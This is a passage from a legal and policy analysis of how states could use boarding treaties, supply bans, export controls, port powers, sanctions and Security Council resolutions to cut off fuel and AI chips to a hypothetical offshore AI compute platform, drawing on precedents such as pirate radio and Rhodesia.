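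### The 2005 SUA Protocol

The SUA Protocol offers a similar procedure to every State that joins. It amends the 1988 Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation, which governments negotiated after the 1985 hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The amended convention requires its parties to criminalize certain conduct and lets them ask to board one another's ships to look for it.

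Article 3bis contains the crimes that concern cargo. According to the text in the International Maritime Organization's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), a person must act "unlawfully and intentionally", and each kind of cargo has a further mental test:

- Explosives or radioactive material: the person knows that someone intends to use them to cause death, serious injury or damage, or to threaten it, in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government.
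- A biological, chemical or nuclear weapon: the person knows what it is.
- Nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it: the person knows that it is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside international safeguards.
- Equipment, materials, software or related technology that contributes significantly to making or delivering such a weapon: the person intends it to be used for that purpose.

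The last test protects trade in dual-use goods, because prosecutors have to prove that the shipper intended the goods to help make or deliver a weapon. A shipper who sends laboratory equipment to a buyer with a bad reputation commits no offence by being careless, or even by suspecting that the equipment will be used for a weapon. Most crew members also commit no offence, because "transport" is defined as initiating, arranging or controlling the movement of the goods.

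Under Article 8bis, a State that wants to board must have reasonable grounds to suspect one of the Convention's offences. It asks the flag State to confirm the ship's nationality and then to authorise a boarding. The flag State can authorise the boarding, search the ship itself, take part in a joint search, or refuse. It can attach conditions to its authorisation. The requesting State may not board under this article without the flag State's express authorisation.

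A party can consent in advance by notifying the IMO. It may let other parties board its ships if it fails to answer a request within four hours, or it may authorise boardings without any further request. The four-hour rule applies only to States that have chosen it, and they can withdraw the notice at any time. Critics who object that the Protocol allows a warship to board because of a slow reply are therefore describing an optional rule. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, reproduces declarations for nine parties. None gives advance consent, but States send such notices to the IMO, so the database may not include them. Denmark's declaration instead limits the effect of its consent. If Denmark authorises a boarding, it agrees only not to complain that the other State infringed its sovereignty, and Danish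 authorities cannot authorise that State to take legal action on Denmark's behalf.

The Protocol's safeguards are more detailed than those in the Marshall Islands agreement. States must consider whether they could act more safely in the next port. Boarding teams must treat people with dignity, let the master contact the owner and the flag State, and use only the minimum force necessary. The State responsible is liable for loss if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify the boarding, or if the State went beyond what was reasonable on the information it had. It must also provide an effective way to claim. The flag State does not become liable just by authorising the boarding.

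The Protocol entered into force in July 2010, and Cyprus became the 54th party in 2025. Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together have about 28% of world tonnage, have joined. The United States ratified it in 2015. Australia, Italy and Britain have signed but not ratified it. Liberia, Malta, the Bahamas, Singapore and China are not on the Dutch list.

France could therefore use the Protocol to ask Panama to let a French frigate search a Panamanian ship, and Panama would have to respond as quickly as possible. France could not use the Protocol to search a Liberian ship, but the United States could ask Liberia for permission under their bilateral agreement.

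### Ordinary chips and diesel

The United States has agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three flag States in the running example, so it knows which office to call and when to expect an answer. But it would still lack a valid reason for a request to board. The Marshall Islands agreement covers ships suspected of carrying WMD, delivery systems or "related materials" to or from States or groups of proliferation concern. Related materials can be "of whatever nature or type", but they must be destined for use in the development, production, use or delivery of WMD.

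This definition covers many kinds of goods, but only if they are meant for a narrow set of purposes. If there were evidence that the platform's operator was helping to design a biological weapon, the definition could cover the server racks and, on a very broad reading, the diesel that powers them. Without such evidence, the agreement does not cover supplies for the platform, even if it is training a dangerous general-purpose model. The flag state's failure to answer a boarding request would not permit boarding either, because deemed consent applies only to a ship reasonably suspected of proliferation.

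The Bahamas agreement comes closer to covering AI chips. Its definition of related materials includes goods on either country's control list that "could be used" for WMD, and it does not require the recipient to be of proliferation concern. AI chips arguably meet this definition, as they do the similar one in Resolution 1540. The United States would also have to show that the transport was "illicit", a word the agreement does not define. A shipment that broke an American licensing rule might count, but the Bahamas could say that the rule did not bind its ship, and it could refuse the boarding anyway. Diesel would fall outside the definition unless one of the lists or arrangements covered it.

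The SUA Protocol is narrower. Selling chips to a company because it pays well does not show an intention to help build a weapon, even if the seller knows that the platform has no safety controls. Diesel fits even less well, because Article 3bis mentions oil only when someone discharges it from a ship to intimidate a population or coerce a government, and the discharge causes or is likely to cause death or serious harm.

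Flag States can still consent to a boarding outside these treaties, as Panama did for the *Centuries*. The Marshall Islands could allow a search for chips this way, but the United States would have to persuade it for each ship. The Marshall Islands would have no deadline to respond, and the United States could not point to a shared rule that the shipment violated.

### What a treaty on AI chips would have to define

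A new treaty could supply that rule. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Articles V and VI would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also track new chips from production onwards and set a presumption against transfers to non-parties or to entities outside a party State. The paper acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and the draft would need more detail to settle the problems that a supply ship raises.

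The limit on controlled chips is very low compared with the number on the example platform. If each of the platform's chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, six chips are within the limit and seven exceed it. One 72-chip rack is about eleven times the limit, and the whole platform is about 3,700 times the limit. Officers would need an official table to convert each chip model into H100-equivalents, because the ratio changes with the kind of calculation. The table would need regular updates as new chips appeared.

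A limit on concentrations also works badly for cargo. A lawful shipment between two monitored data centers could easily exceed 16 H100-equivalents while at sea, and a ship is not a monitored facility. The treaty would therefore need a transit certificate naming the sender, the chips and the approved destination. It would also need to add up deliveries to the same buyer, because otherwise an operator could divide 24,000 chips into 4,000 parcels of six, each under the limit.

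Fuel would need a separate rule. The same diesel can power a fishing boat or an AI platform, so a treaty could restrict it only by destination, for instance by banning all supplies to a listed platform. Such a ban would cover the tankers that deliver fuel every 40 days. It would also cover food and safety equipment unless the treaty exempted them, and fewer flag States might accept it.

The presumption against transfers works well when a buyer and its data center are in the same country. The example platform belongs to an American company, flies Liberia's flag and floats on the high seas. If the United States were a party and Liberia were not, the company could argue that it was an entity inside a party State, even though its chips would be far from any inspector. The treaty could avoid this argument by defining prohibited recipients according to where the chips will operate and whether that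 site is monitored, regardless of the owner's nationality.

A presumption also allows exceptions. An export official can spend several weeks weighing them, but an officer boarding a ship needs a clear answer within hours. A public list of approved sites would provide one, and would be easier to apply than the test in the Marshall Islands agreement, which can depend on whether someone is "believed to be" seeking WMD.

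If drafters copied the SUA test for dual-use goods, prosecutors would have to prove that a shipper intended the chips for prohibited training. Most sellers would reply that they intended only to make a sale. Under a better rule, reasonable suspicion could justify a search, and a missing or false certificate could justify holding the chips. Criminal punishment could require proof that the person knew the chips were going to an unapproved site. This would protect a captain who carried sealed containers with convincing papers from punishment, but still let officers stop the cargo. Carriers might object to delays caused by a customer's false paperwork, which is one reason to settle compensation in advance.

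**Identification during a search.** A boarding team could find 33 containers of racks on a small cargo ship, but it may be unable to find a single container in the middle of a stack on a large container ship before the ship reaches port. Seven loose chips would also be hard to find, since they would fit in a suitcase. Once the team has found the chips, it could check their serial numbers against the production records that the draft agreement calls for. Smugglers can alter labels, so each chip would ideally have a hard-to-fake identifier that inspectors could read electronically. The team would also need quick access to the records, which manufacturers and governments may want to keep secret.

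The SUA Protocol favors searching a ship in its next port, but a ship carrying racks straight to the platform might unload them before calling at another port. The treaty would have to let officers divert the ship to a port, as well as search it at sea.

**Compensation.** At roughly $3 million a rack, the platform's 330 racks would cost about $1 billion. At 5% interest, each day's delay would cost the owner about $140,000, not counting lost business. The record award in the *Heroic Idun* case, about US$12.1 million and €2 million, would cover only around three months of that interest. A government with doubtful intelligence might let the ship pass to avoid such a bill. The treaty could set a daily rate for wrongful delay and pay it from a common fund. As under the SUA Protocol, an owner would lose the claim if the ship had done something to justify the suspicion.

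### Flag States that do not join

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a State that has not accepted it. If Panama stayed out of a chip treaty, the treaty would give no one the right to board a Panamanian ship on the high seas, even if every other State joined. A widely accepted ban might in time become customary law, but a State that objected persistently while the custom was forming could remain exempt. A customary ban on supplying unmonitored platforms would not necessarily include a right to board.

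The draft agreement relies on the United States and China to attract nearly all other States, with access to AI infrastructure and security benefits as rewards, and economic sanctions where these are not enough. Article XII also provides for action against dangerous AI development, but a treaty cannot by itself make it lawful to use force against a ship from a State that has not joined it.

Even if treaties covered nearly all of the world fleet, an operator would still have ships to choose from. The fleet has about 112,500 vessels, so a treaty that covered 99% of them would leave out more than 1,000. The operator of the example platform needs one small tanker every 40 days and a single cargo ship for the racks. The share of tonnage covered is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined buyer could find a carrier. It is more useful for judging how conspicuous that carrier would be, because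 a navy could watch 1,000 ships much more easily than 100,000.

The platform's flag State may matter more than the tanker's. If Liberia joined the treaty and the platform stayed on its register, Liberia would have to bring the chips under monitoring or have them removed, and it could invite another party's inspectors aboard. The operator could move the platform to a non-party's register, but it would need a government willing to protect an unmonitored AI project from the United States and China.

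## Cutting off supplies on land: offshore radio laws, export controls and port powers

A State needs nobody's consent to stop diesel leaving its fuel terminals or AI chips leaving its factories. European governments took this approach in the 1960s against radio stations that broadcast from ships just outside territorial waters. They could not lawfully board most of the ships, so they punished people who supplied them. Governments could treat an offshore compute platform the same way, using criminal law, export controls, port powers and sanctions. These measures have a firmer legal basis than boarding a Panamanian tanker without consent, but the platform could still buy supplies in any State that has not adopted them.

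### Laws against supplying radio ships

The first offshore radio station appeared in 1958, and by the mid-1960s as many as eleven were operating off northern Europe, according to *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting* (Robertson, 1982). They played pop music and sold advertising, while most European countries had a state broadcaster that offered little of either. International radio regulations had banned broadcasting from ships outside national territory since 1959 but left enforcement to each State. Only the flag State could act against a ship on the high seas. One of the two ships of Radio Caroline, the best-known British station, reportedly flew Panama's flag.

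The stations still depended on the shore for fuel, food and fresh crews, and Robertson points out that their advertising income had to come mainly from the country where people could hear them. Hansard (1964), the record of the British Parliament, lists laws that Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden passed in 1962 to punish financial or technical support for the stations. Each country also treated the others' nationals like its own, so a Dane could not escape Swedish law by pleading Danish nationality.

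The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) extended the method to a wider group of States. Each party had to make it a crime to run a station on a ship or aircraft outside national territory, or to knowingly help one. Help included providing supplies, providing or repairing equipment, transporting people or goods, and arranging advertisements. A party had to punish its own nationals for helping a station, even from a foreign ship at sea. It had to punish foreigners only for what they did on its territory, on its ships or aircraft, or on other floating objects under its jurisdiction. The Agreement exempted help to a ship in distress and did not give anyone a right to board foreign ships.

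The UK Parliament passed the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* before Britain ratified the Agreement in November 1967. The Act made it a crime to supply goods to a broadcasting ship, carry people or goods to it, or hire its crew. Prosecutors had to show that the supplier knew about the broadcasts or had reasonable cause to believe they were being made. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. The table applies the Act to a foreign radio ship on the high seas.

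| Supplier | Offence under the 1967 Act? |
|---|---|
| A merchant who sells the station fuel in an English port | Yes |
| A Dutch captain delivering the fuel in a British-registered boat | Yes |
| A British captain delivering it in a Panamanian boat | Yes, because of the captain's nationality |
| A Dutch company delivering it in a Dutch boat from a Dutch port | No, though anyone in Britain who arranged the trip would commit one |

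A similar law against supplying unlicensed AI platforms would be legally safest where it covered sales, loading and contracts on land. The rule on nationals aboard foreign ships is more doubtful after the *Norstar* judgment, which left refuelling on the high seas to the flag State's laws. Britain could defend its radio law by pointing to the international ban on the broadcasts themselves, but there is no comparable ban on running AI chips at sea.

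Supplying an offshore radio station is still an offence in Britain, punishable by an unlimited fine, two years in prison and confiscation of the vessel, according to *MGN 366 Amendment 1*, a government guidance note for shipping. The risk of losing the ship would probably worry even a captain who was not worried by a fine.

### REM Island and Article 109

Governments could do more against stations on structures fixed to the seabed. A Dutch company put up REM Island, a steel platform off Noordwijk and outside Dutch territorial waters, and began broadcasting radio and television from it in August 1964. The Dutch parliament responded with the *Wet installaties Noordzee* (1964). The law took effect on 5 December and applied Dutch criminal law to everyone on installations fixed to the Dutch part of the North Sea continental shelf.

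Twelve days later, three navy helicopters lowered police onto the platform at sunrise. Knot (2023), in *42 jaar bleef het REM platform op zee bestaan*, describes how the first officer to reach the deck, Captain Gerritsen, had to switch off the transmitter because the aerial stretched across it was live. The police sealed the equipment and removed vital parts. They arrested nobody but reported five technicians for prosecution.

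The owners had tried to protect the station from Dutch action by selling it a few days earlier to a London company, whose two shareholders had each invested one pound. The company's director announced a protest, but Britain did not treat the platform as British. In the House of Lords, Lord Hobson's government colleagues preferred joint European action to raids by one country.

 Robertson notes that no other State had a claim to protect the platform, which made the raid much easier than boarding a foreign ship.

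Britain dealt with radio stations on abandoned wartime forts in the Thames Estuary by redrawing its baselines in 1964. This brought the forts inside its territorial sea, where the 1967 Act applied to everyone. Britain was reluctant to claim powers further out, partly because it was resisting Iceland's attempts to extend its fishing limits and did not want to set a precedent. A government that doesn't want other states to interfere with its ships has the same reason today to be cautious about claiming powers over AI platforms beyond its territorial sea.

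UNCLOS later gave States the power over radio ships that they had lacked in the 1960s. Under Article 109, several States may prosecute unauthorised broadcasting from the high seas: the ship's flag State, the State where an installation is registered, the broadcaster's home State, any State that can receive the transmissions, and any State whose authorised radio traffic suffers interference. Each may also arrest the people or ship engaged in the broadcasting and seize the equipment. A boat that only delivers fuel is probably not engaged in broadcasting, so domestic law remains the main tool against suppliers.

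A treaty on AI platforms could copy Article 109 by giving jurisdiction to any State that the computing seriously affects. That test would be much harder to apply than the one for broadcasts. Anyone with a receiver can tell whether a broadcast reaches a country, but a model trained at sea may affect every country or none.

### How well the supply bans worked

The British ban closed most stations quickly. Radio London had promised to stay on the air but shut down on 14 August 1967, hours before the Act took effect. Its sales company had not found enough international advertisers to replace the British ones, according to *No Man Will Ever Forget Monday August 14th Nineteen Hundred and Sixty-Seven*, a history of the closures.

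Radio Caroline carried on by moving its base to the Netherlands, which had not yet banned supplies to radio ships. The station's own history, *Defiance, Defeat and Retribution*, describes long and expensive supply trips, shortages and falling morale. The Dutch supply company lost patience over unpaid bills. On 3 March 1968, its tugs cut the anchor chains of both ships and towed them to the Netherlands, where creditors had them impounded. The ban therefore took more than six months to silence Caroline, and it worked by making the station poorer rather than by cutting off its fuel.

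The gap in Dutch law soon attracted other stations. On 1 September 1970, three were operating off the Dutch coast, according to CEPT's *Illicit Radio Broadcasting Transmissions* (1971), a recommendation by Europe's postal and telecommunications authorities. Governments had tried technical countermeasures against one of them, Radio North Sea International, but the station could move its ship and change frequency. The authorities concluded that governments had to interrupt the supply of staff, goods and services.

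A Dutch ban followed in August 1974, twelve years after the Nordic laws, but Ship Technology's *Pirate radio* recounts that Caroline still continued in various forms. *Sinking the radio pirates*, a study of British policy from 1964 to 1991, finds that governments first controlled activities inside Britain and later acted at sea. In 1989, Dutch and British officials boarded Caroline's last ship and removed equipment. In 1990, Parliament added boarding powers to the 1967 Act.

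Supply bans were probably only part of the reason offshore radio ended. The BBC started a pop station in 1967, and supporters of REM Island's television service founded TROS, which became a lawful Dutch broadcaster. These changes removed much of the reason for broadcasting from sea. An AI company that moved offshore only because it could not get a grid connection might likewise come back if it got one, but a company trying to avoid safety rules would not.

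A ban by one country would also affect the platform less than it affected the radio ships. Robertson thought that a station with a foreign ship, foreign staff and foreign advertisers was unlikely to last, because its advertisers needed to sell to its listeners. An AI platform can sell computing to customers anywhere, or train a model for its owner without having any customers.

### US export controls and a platform at sea

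Export controls already restrict the supply of AI chips in some of the ways the radio laws restricted fuel and transmitters. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sending an item out of the United States is an export, whatever its destination. Racks shipped from Houston to a platform on the high seas are therefore exports, even though they never reach another country. Shipping them to a platform moored on the American continental shelf may not be an export, because the export regulations count that shelf as part of the United States.

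The law is less clear if the racks leave from Singapore. The Act defines a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another. The high seas are not a country, so the operator could argue that the voyage needs no American permission. Officials could reply that the platform's flag State is the destination, or that the exporter concealed the real destination when first shipping the chips to Singapore. A short amendment covering vessels and structures at sea would settle the question.

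Chips made outside the United States can also fall under US export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that more than a dozen "foreign direct product" rules cover goods made abroad with US technology, even if they never enter the United States. Each rule applies only to particular goods, countries or companies. Nvidia's chips, made mostly in Taiwan, are covered on this basis and also because Nvidia designs them in the United States.

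Under the chip controls that US officials were enforcing in early 2026, whether an export needed a licence depended mainly on the destination and on who owned the buyer. The controls covered China, Russia and some other countries, but not Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands. If officials treated the platform's flag State as the destination, an American company could probably send 330 racks to its Liberian-flagged platform without a licence, unless it knew of a prohibited use or user.

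The broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration adopted in January 2025, would have rationed computing power country by country across most of the world. Morgan Lewis reports that by February 2026 the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the rule but had not formally repealed it. If it were enforced, supplying this platform would be much more likely to require a licence, though the rule was written for data centers on land.

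Since 2023, the controls have also covered companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even when the chips go somewhere else. The Commerce Department's 2026 guidance also addresses Chinese-owned entities abroad. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the licence requirement by registering the platform in Liberia and putting a Singaporean subsidiary in charge of it.

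The American rules also apply to people who assist a violation. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may sell, finance, transport, store, use or service a controlled item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The list resembles the acts of collaboration in the 1965 Agreement and could cover the shipowner who carries the racks and the technician who repairs them. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, similar to the "reasonable cause to believe" in the British radio law. But the prohibition applies only if there is a violation, so helping to deliver racks that needed no licence would not breach it.

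US guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs for sellers, including an unknown installation address and an operator who cannot show that the data center has enough power and cooling. It also calls for extra scrutiny of sites above 10 megawatts, a fifth of the example platform's capacity. A seller who knew that the racks were going to a ship with no fixed location would struggle to claim that nothing looked unusual.

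### How chips get past the controls

Evidence from China suggests that a determined buyer can get controlled chips, at least in moderate numbers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced several routes in public records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips through little-known intermediaries between July 2025 and January 2026. Traders also diverted 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

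C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China, though such ties would not prove that the company diverted chips. The case shows how hard it can be to identify a buyer, even when its purchases are very large.

These documented cases involve far fewer chips than the CNAS estimate of about 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024. That estimate, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), uses a statistical model based on press reports and other known cases. It is only a rough guide, but the size of individual deals gives it some support. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100 chips. Smuggled chips in 2024 took weeks rather than months to arrive and cost little more than legal ones.

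Enforcement was thin, with just six US Bureau of Industry and Security export control officers covering East, South and Southeast Asia. Sellers often did not know where their chips ended up. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gave sellers little reason to find out, because criminal penalties required a wilful violation.

The controls' failure rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many smuggling attempts they stopped or discouraged. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024. Even if the controls often failed, they could still have kept China well short of what it would have bought without them.

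Unlike a buyer in China, the operator of an offshore platform would not have to get chips past another country's customs after loading them. But a 50 MW platform would be harder to supply in other ways, because it is large, visible from above and needs a crew. If investigators learned that the platform held smuggled chips, they could trace the sellers and cut off repairs and replacements.

Grunewald and Fist propose that chips carry software that lets their owner prove the chips are not in China. A chip on the high seas would pass that test, so the software would instead have to confirm that the chip was at an approved site.

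### What a port State can do

A supply ship in port is under the port State's full authority, whatever flag it flies. Customs officers can hold goods that lack a required licence or are missing from the manifest, as with the *BBC China*. Most States require ships to get customs clearance before sailing, and can withhold it if the declared destination is false or the cargo lacks a required permit. For the example platform, a State could require a permit for any bulk fuel bound for a delivery point at sea.

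Safety inspections offer another ground for detention. Inspectors in most of the world's large ports can hold a ship with serious defects until the owner repairs them. A well-kept tanker would pass, however, and holding it on a pretext could expose the port State to a claim for compensation.

A port State can also refuse to let a ship in. Foreign merchant ships have no general right under international law to enter a port, although ships in distress usually do, and trade and shipping treaties may grant access. A tanker that has to load 10,000 tonnes of diesel every 40 days needs a port far more often than the platform does. A State could announce that ships that have supplied the platform may not load fuel, change crew or be repaired in its ports.

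Fishing law already provides a close model for a port ban on ships that refuel an AI platform. The 2009 Agreement on Port State Measures requires its parties to deny the use of their ports to foreign vessels that have engaged in illegal fishing or supported it, including by providing fuel or other supplies at sea. The agreement is based on conservation rules that many States accept, though, so a port ban on AI suppliers would be easier to defend if it were also based on a shared rule.

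Refusing a ship entry is also legally safer than letting it in and then seizing it for what it did at sea. In *Norstar*, Italy broke the law by having a tanker seized in port for sales the ship had made on the high seas. A port State that turns a tanker away does not punish the delivery as a crime, and the owner can still trade elsewhere.

### Sanctions on suppliers and insurers

Sanctions can reach companies that never use the sanctioning State's ports. A government can forbid its own banks and firms to deal with the platform, its fuel supplier or the tanker's owner. The United States can also threaten to cut foreign companies off from its financial system if they keep trading with these targets. Many governments object to such secondary sanctions, but a bank in Singapore or Dubai may comply anyway because it needs dollars more than it needs one tanker owner's account.

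Insurance is a useful target because a few insurers dominate the market. The twelve mutual insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims such as pollution and injury. States that have joined the 2001 Bunkers Convention require ships above 1,000 gross tons to have proof of insurance against fuel spills before entering their ports. If Britain, Norway, Japan and the other States where the clubs operate banned cover for ships supplying the platform, most respectable tanker owners would refuse the work.

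The sanctions on Russian oil show what would happen next. From December 2022, the G7 countries barred their insurers and shipping firms from handling Russian crude sold above a price cap. Russia and its traders responded with a shadow fleet that had obscure insurance. The European Union has since banned more than 500 ships from its ports and from European services, yet Russian oil still reaches buyers. That trade involved thousands of cargoes, while the platform needs only about nine a year. Its operator would have to find just one shipowner willing to accept the risk, and could pay that owner well.

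Governments may find it easier to pressure a satellite company than a tanker owner. The platform needs a fast link to serve customers, few companies can provide one far from land, and all of them need government licences. Cutting the link would stop most of the platform's sales even if it still had plenty of fuel. It would have less effect on an operator training its own model, who could bring the data aboard and carry the finished model ashore on a few drives.

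### How many States would have to cooperate

| Supply | Who could provide it | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel | More than 100 coastal States | Nearly every State with a fuel port in range |
| New AI chips | Mainly companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, with a separate industry in China | A handful of governments, including China's |
| Chips already sold | Any State with large data centers or chip dealers | Dozens, with checks after sale |
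| Engine and cooling parts | Manufacturers in many industrial States and dealers in most big ports | Most of those States |

Diesel is the hardest supply to control because the operator can buy it from distant ports. A small tanker travelling at 12 knots covers about 290 nautical miles a day. If it spends four days of each 40-day cycle loading and unloading, it can sail for 18 days each way and fetch fuel from 5,200 nautical miles away. A platform in the mid-Atlantic could therefore buy diesel from ports in the Americas, Europe and Africa.

 

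If one State, or even ten, refused to supply an offshore data center, its supplies would only travel farther and cost more, as Radio Caroline's did after the British ban. The Security Council, which has limited fuel sales to North Korea, could cover every State with one binding order.

Cutting off new chips requires the cooperation of far fewer governments. The United States controls the leading designs, Taiwan makes most of the processors and South Korea makes much of the memory. China is the main exception because it makes its own AI chips, though developers have found these less attractive. Grunewald and Fist count 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, of which only two were trained with Chinese chips. An operator cut off from Nvidia could still use slower Chinese chips and burn more diesel to do the same work. Without China's help, export controls would make the platform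 slower and more expensive but might not stop it from getting AI chips.

Once chips are in circulation, keeping them from the platform depends on many more States. A data center in Malaysia or the Gulf could resell racks to the platform years after a properly licensed purchase, and only the local authorities could easily check that the racks were still there. This is a reason to act early, when a few companies know where each chip is going.

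Ordinary spare parts, such as pumps, filters and fuel injectors, are nearly as hard to control as diesel, because they fit other ships' engines and a crew boat can carry a year's supply. Replacement chips and the specialised parts of AI racks are easier to restrict, because they come from the same few companies as the originals. If the platform lost access to them, the operator could repair some racks with parts from failed ones, and computing power would fall gradually as working hardware ran out.

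## Security Council orders to inspect and seize cargo

Only the UN Security Council can order every government to stop selling diesel to an offshore data center, or let navies board a Panamanian tanker over Panama's objection. The Council has used both powers, even against shipments of ordinary fuel. More often, its members have agreed to ban a trade without letting navies enforce the ban at sea.

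### How a resolution overrides the flag State

The Council's power comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, it must first find that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force, such as trade bans, under Article 41, or approve military action under Article 42. Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty. Panama therefore could not cite its exclusive jurisdiction under UNCLOS as a reason to refuse a Council decision.

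A resolution needs nine votes in favor from the fifteen members. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, a long-standing practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971.

A Chapter VII resolution lets a warship stop and board other ships only if its wording grants that power. "Decides" normally creates a duty, "authorizes" gives permission and "calls upon" usually makes a request. The table compares five models.

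| Model | Who may act at sea | Which ships | Flag State's consent | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, 1966 | Britain | Ships reasonably believed to be taking oil for Rhodesia to one port, Beira | Not needed | None |
| Iraq, 1990 | States helping Kuwait that had naval forces in the area | All ships going in or out | Not needed | None |
| WMD, 2004 | Nobody gains a new power | None | Needed, as before | None |
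| North Korea, 2009–2017 | Any State | Ships reasonably believed to carry banned cargo | Needed | None |
| Libya, 2016 | Any State, alone or through a regional organisation | Ships reasonably believed to carry arms to or from Libya | The navy must first try in good faith to get it | 12 months, renewable |

### Oil for Rhodesia

The closest precedent for stopping the platform's diesel is the effort to cut off Southern Rhodesia's oil in the 1960s. In November 1965, the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a landlocked British colony, declared independence. The Security Council asked States to stop supplying it with oil, which reached Rhodesia through a pipeline from Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. In early April 1966, a British frigate met the tanker *Joanna V* on its way to Beira. The frigate had no authority to use force, so the tanker continued to the port. A second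 tanker, the *Manuela*, was also approaching.

On 9 April, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 221 (1966)*. It found a threat to the peace and called upon Britain to keep tankers believed to be carrying oil for Southern Rhodesia from reaching Beira, "by the use of force if necessary". Britain could also arrest the *Joanna V* as it left Beira if it had unloaded its oil there. The next day, a British frigate stopped the *Manuela* and turned it away. The resolution does not cite Chapter VII, and "calls upon" is normally weak language, but the phrase about force left little doubt that the Council had authorized it. France and the Soviet Union were among the five members that abstained.

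The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira until Mozambique became independent in 1975, and the pipeline stayed shut. Rhodesia still got oil overland from South Africa and through Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), a Mozambican port that Resolution 221 did not cover. A British inquiry found in 1978 that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had taken part in the trade. The patrol closed the most convenient route and probably made oil more expensive, but the minority government stayed in power until 1979.

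An offshore platform would be easier to cut off than Rhodesia was, because all its diesel has to come by ship, whereas Rhodesia had a neighbour that could supply it by rail. A resolution that named the platform, rather than a port, as the forbidden destination would cover every route. The operator would then have to hide the fuel's destination, for example by transferring it between tankers at sea.

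### All shipping to and from Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, but Iraqi ships kept exporting oil. Nineteen days after the ban, the Council's *Resolution 665 (1990)* called upon States cooperating with Kuwait's government and sending naval forces to the area to "halt all inward and outward maritime shipping" and check its cargoes and destinations. Thirteen members voted for it, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. The navies could stop a ship without suspecting it of a violation or asking its flag State for permission.

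They could use "such measures commensurate to the specific circumstances as may be necessary". China voted in favour but said that the phrase did not allow force. The United States and Britain thought it did, and coalition warships fired warning shots at ships that would not stop. By the end of the war in early 1991, the coalition had boarded nearly 1,000 merchant ships. The vague phrase helped win votes, but it left naval captains less certain than the Beira wording had.

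A power to halt all shipping would disrupt a lot of innocent trade if the platform were near a busy strait. It would disrupt less in the southern Pacific, where almost any ship that came within a few miles of the platform would be there to supply it.

### National controls under Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which does not target any one country, obliges every State to pass laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to control its borders, exports and the goods that pass through its ports. For shipments already at sea, paragraph 10 only calls upon States to take "cooperative action" consistent with international law.

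According to the Acronym Institute, the resolution's sponsors asked States in early drafts "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments", but China got the word "interdict" removed.

Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* reports that governments described the resolution differently. Germany's ambassador said it "does not foresee any unilateral enforcement measures", and a British diplomat said it was not about coercion. An American official called it the toughest mandate the UN could give. The American was right that the duty to pass laws is binding, but the resolution gave warships no right to board ships.

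A similar resolution on AI chips would oblige every State to have export controls, including the States from which an operator can now buy freely. It would probably face the objection that Pakistan raised in 2004. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) summarises Pakistan's view that a body of fifteen States is not representative and cannot legislate for the world. Pakistan still voted for the 2004 resolution, and the Council has since extended the mandate of the committee that oversees it until November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

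The bigger weakness is that each State decides for itself which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", so a government that wanted the platform's business could pass a law on chips and rarely enforce it.

### North Korea and the flag State's veto

The Security Council's measures against North Korea are much stricter on trade, but they still require the flag State's consent for boarding on the high seas. *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, adopted after North Korea's second nuclear test, calls upon States to inspect suspect ships there with that consent. If a flag State such as Panama refused, it would have to order its ship into a suitable port for inspection.

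The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* added a penalty for refusing inspection. If a flag state such as Panama neither consented to an inspection at sea nor sent the ship to port for one, or if the crew disobeyed the flag state's orders, the Council's sanctions committee would consider blacklisting the ship. If the committee blacklisted it, the flag state would have to remove it from its register. An early American draft would have let navies use force against blacklisted ships, but Russia and China would not accept that. The Council adopted the final text under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which excludes armed force.

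The rest of the system works through what States must forbid at home and in their ports:

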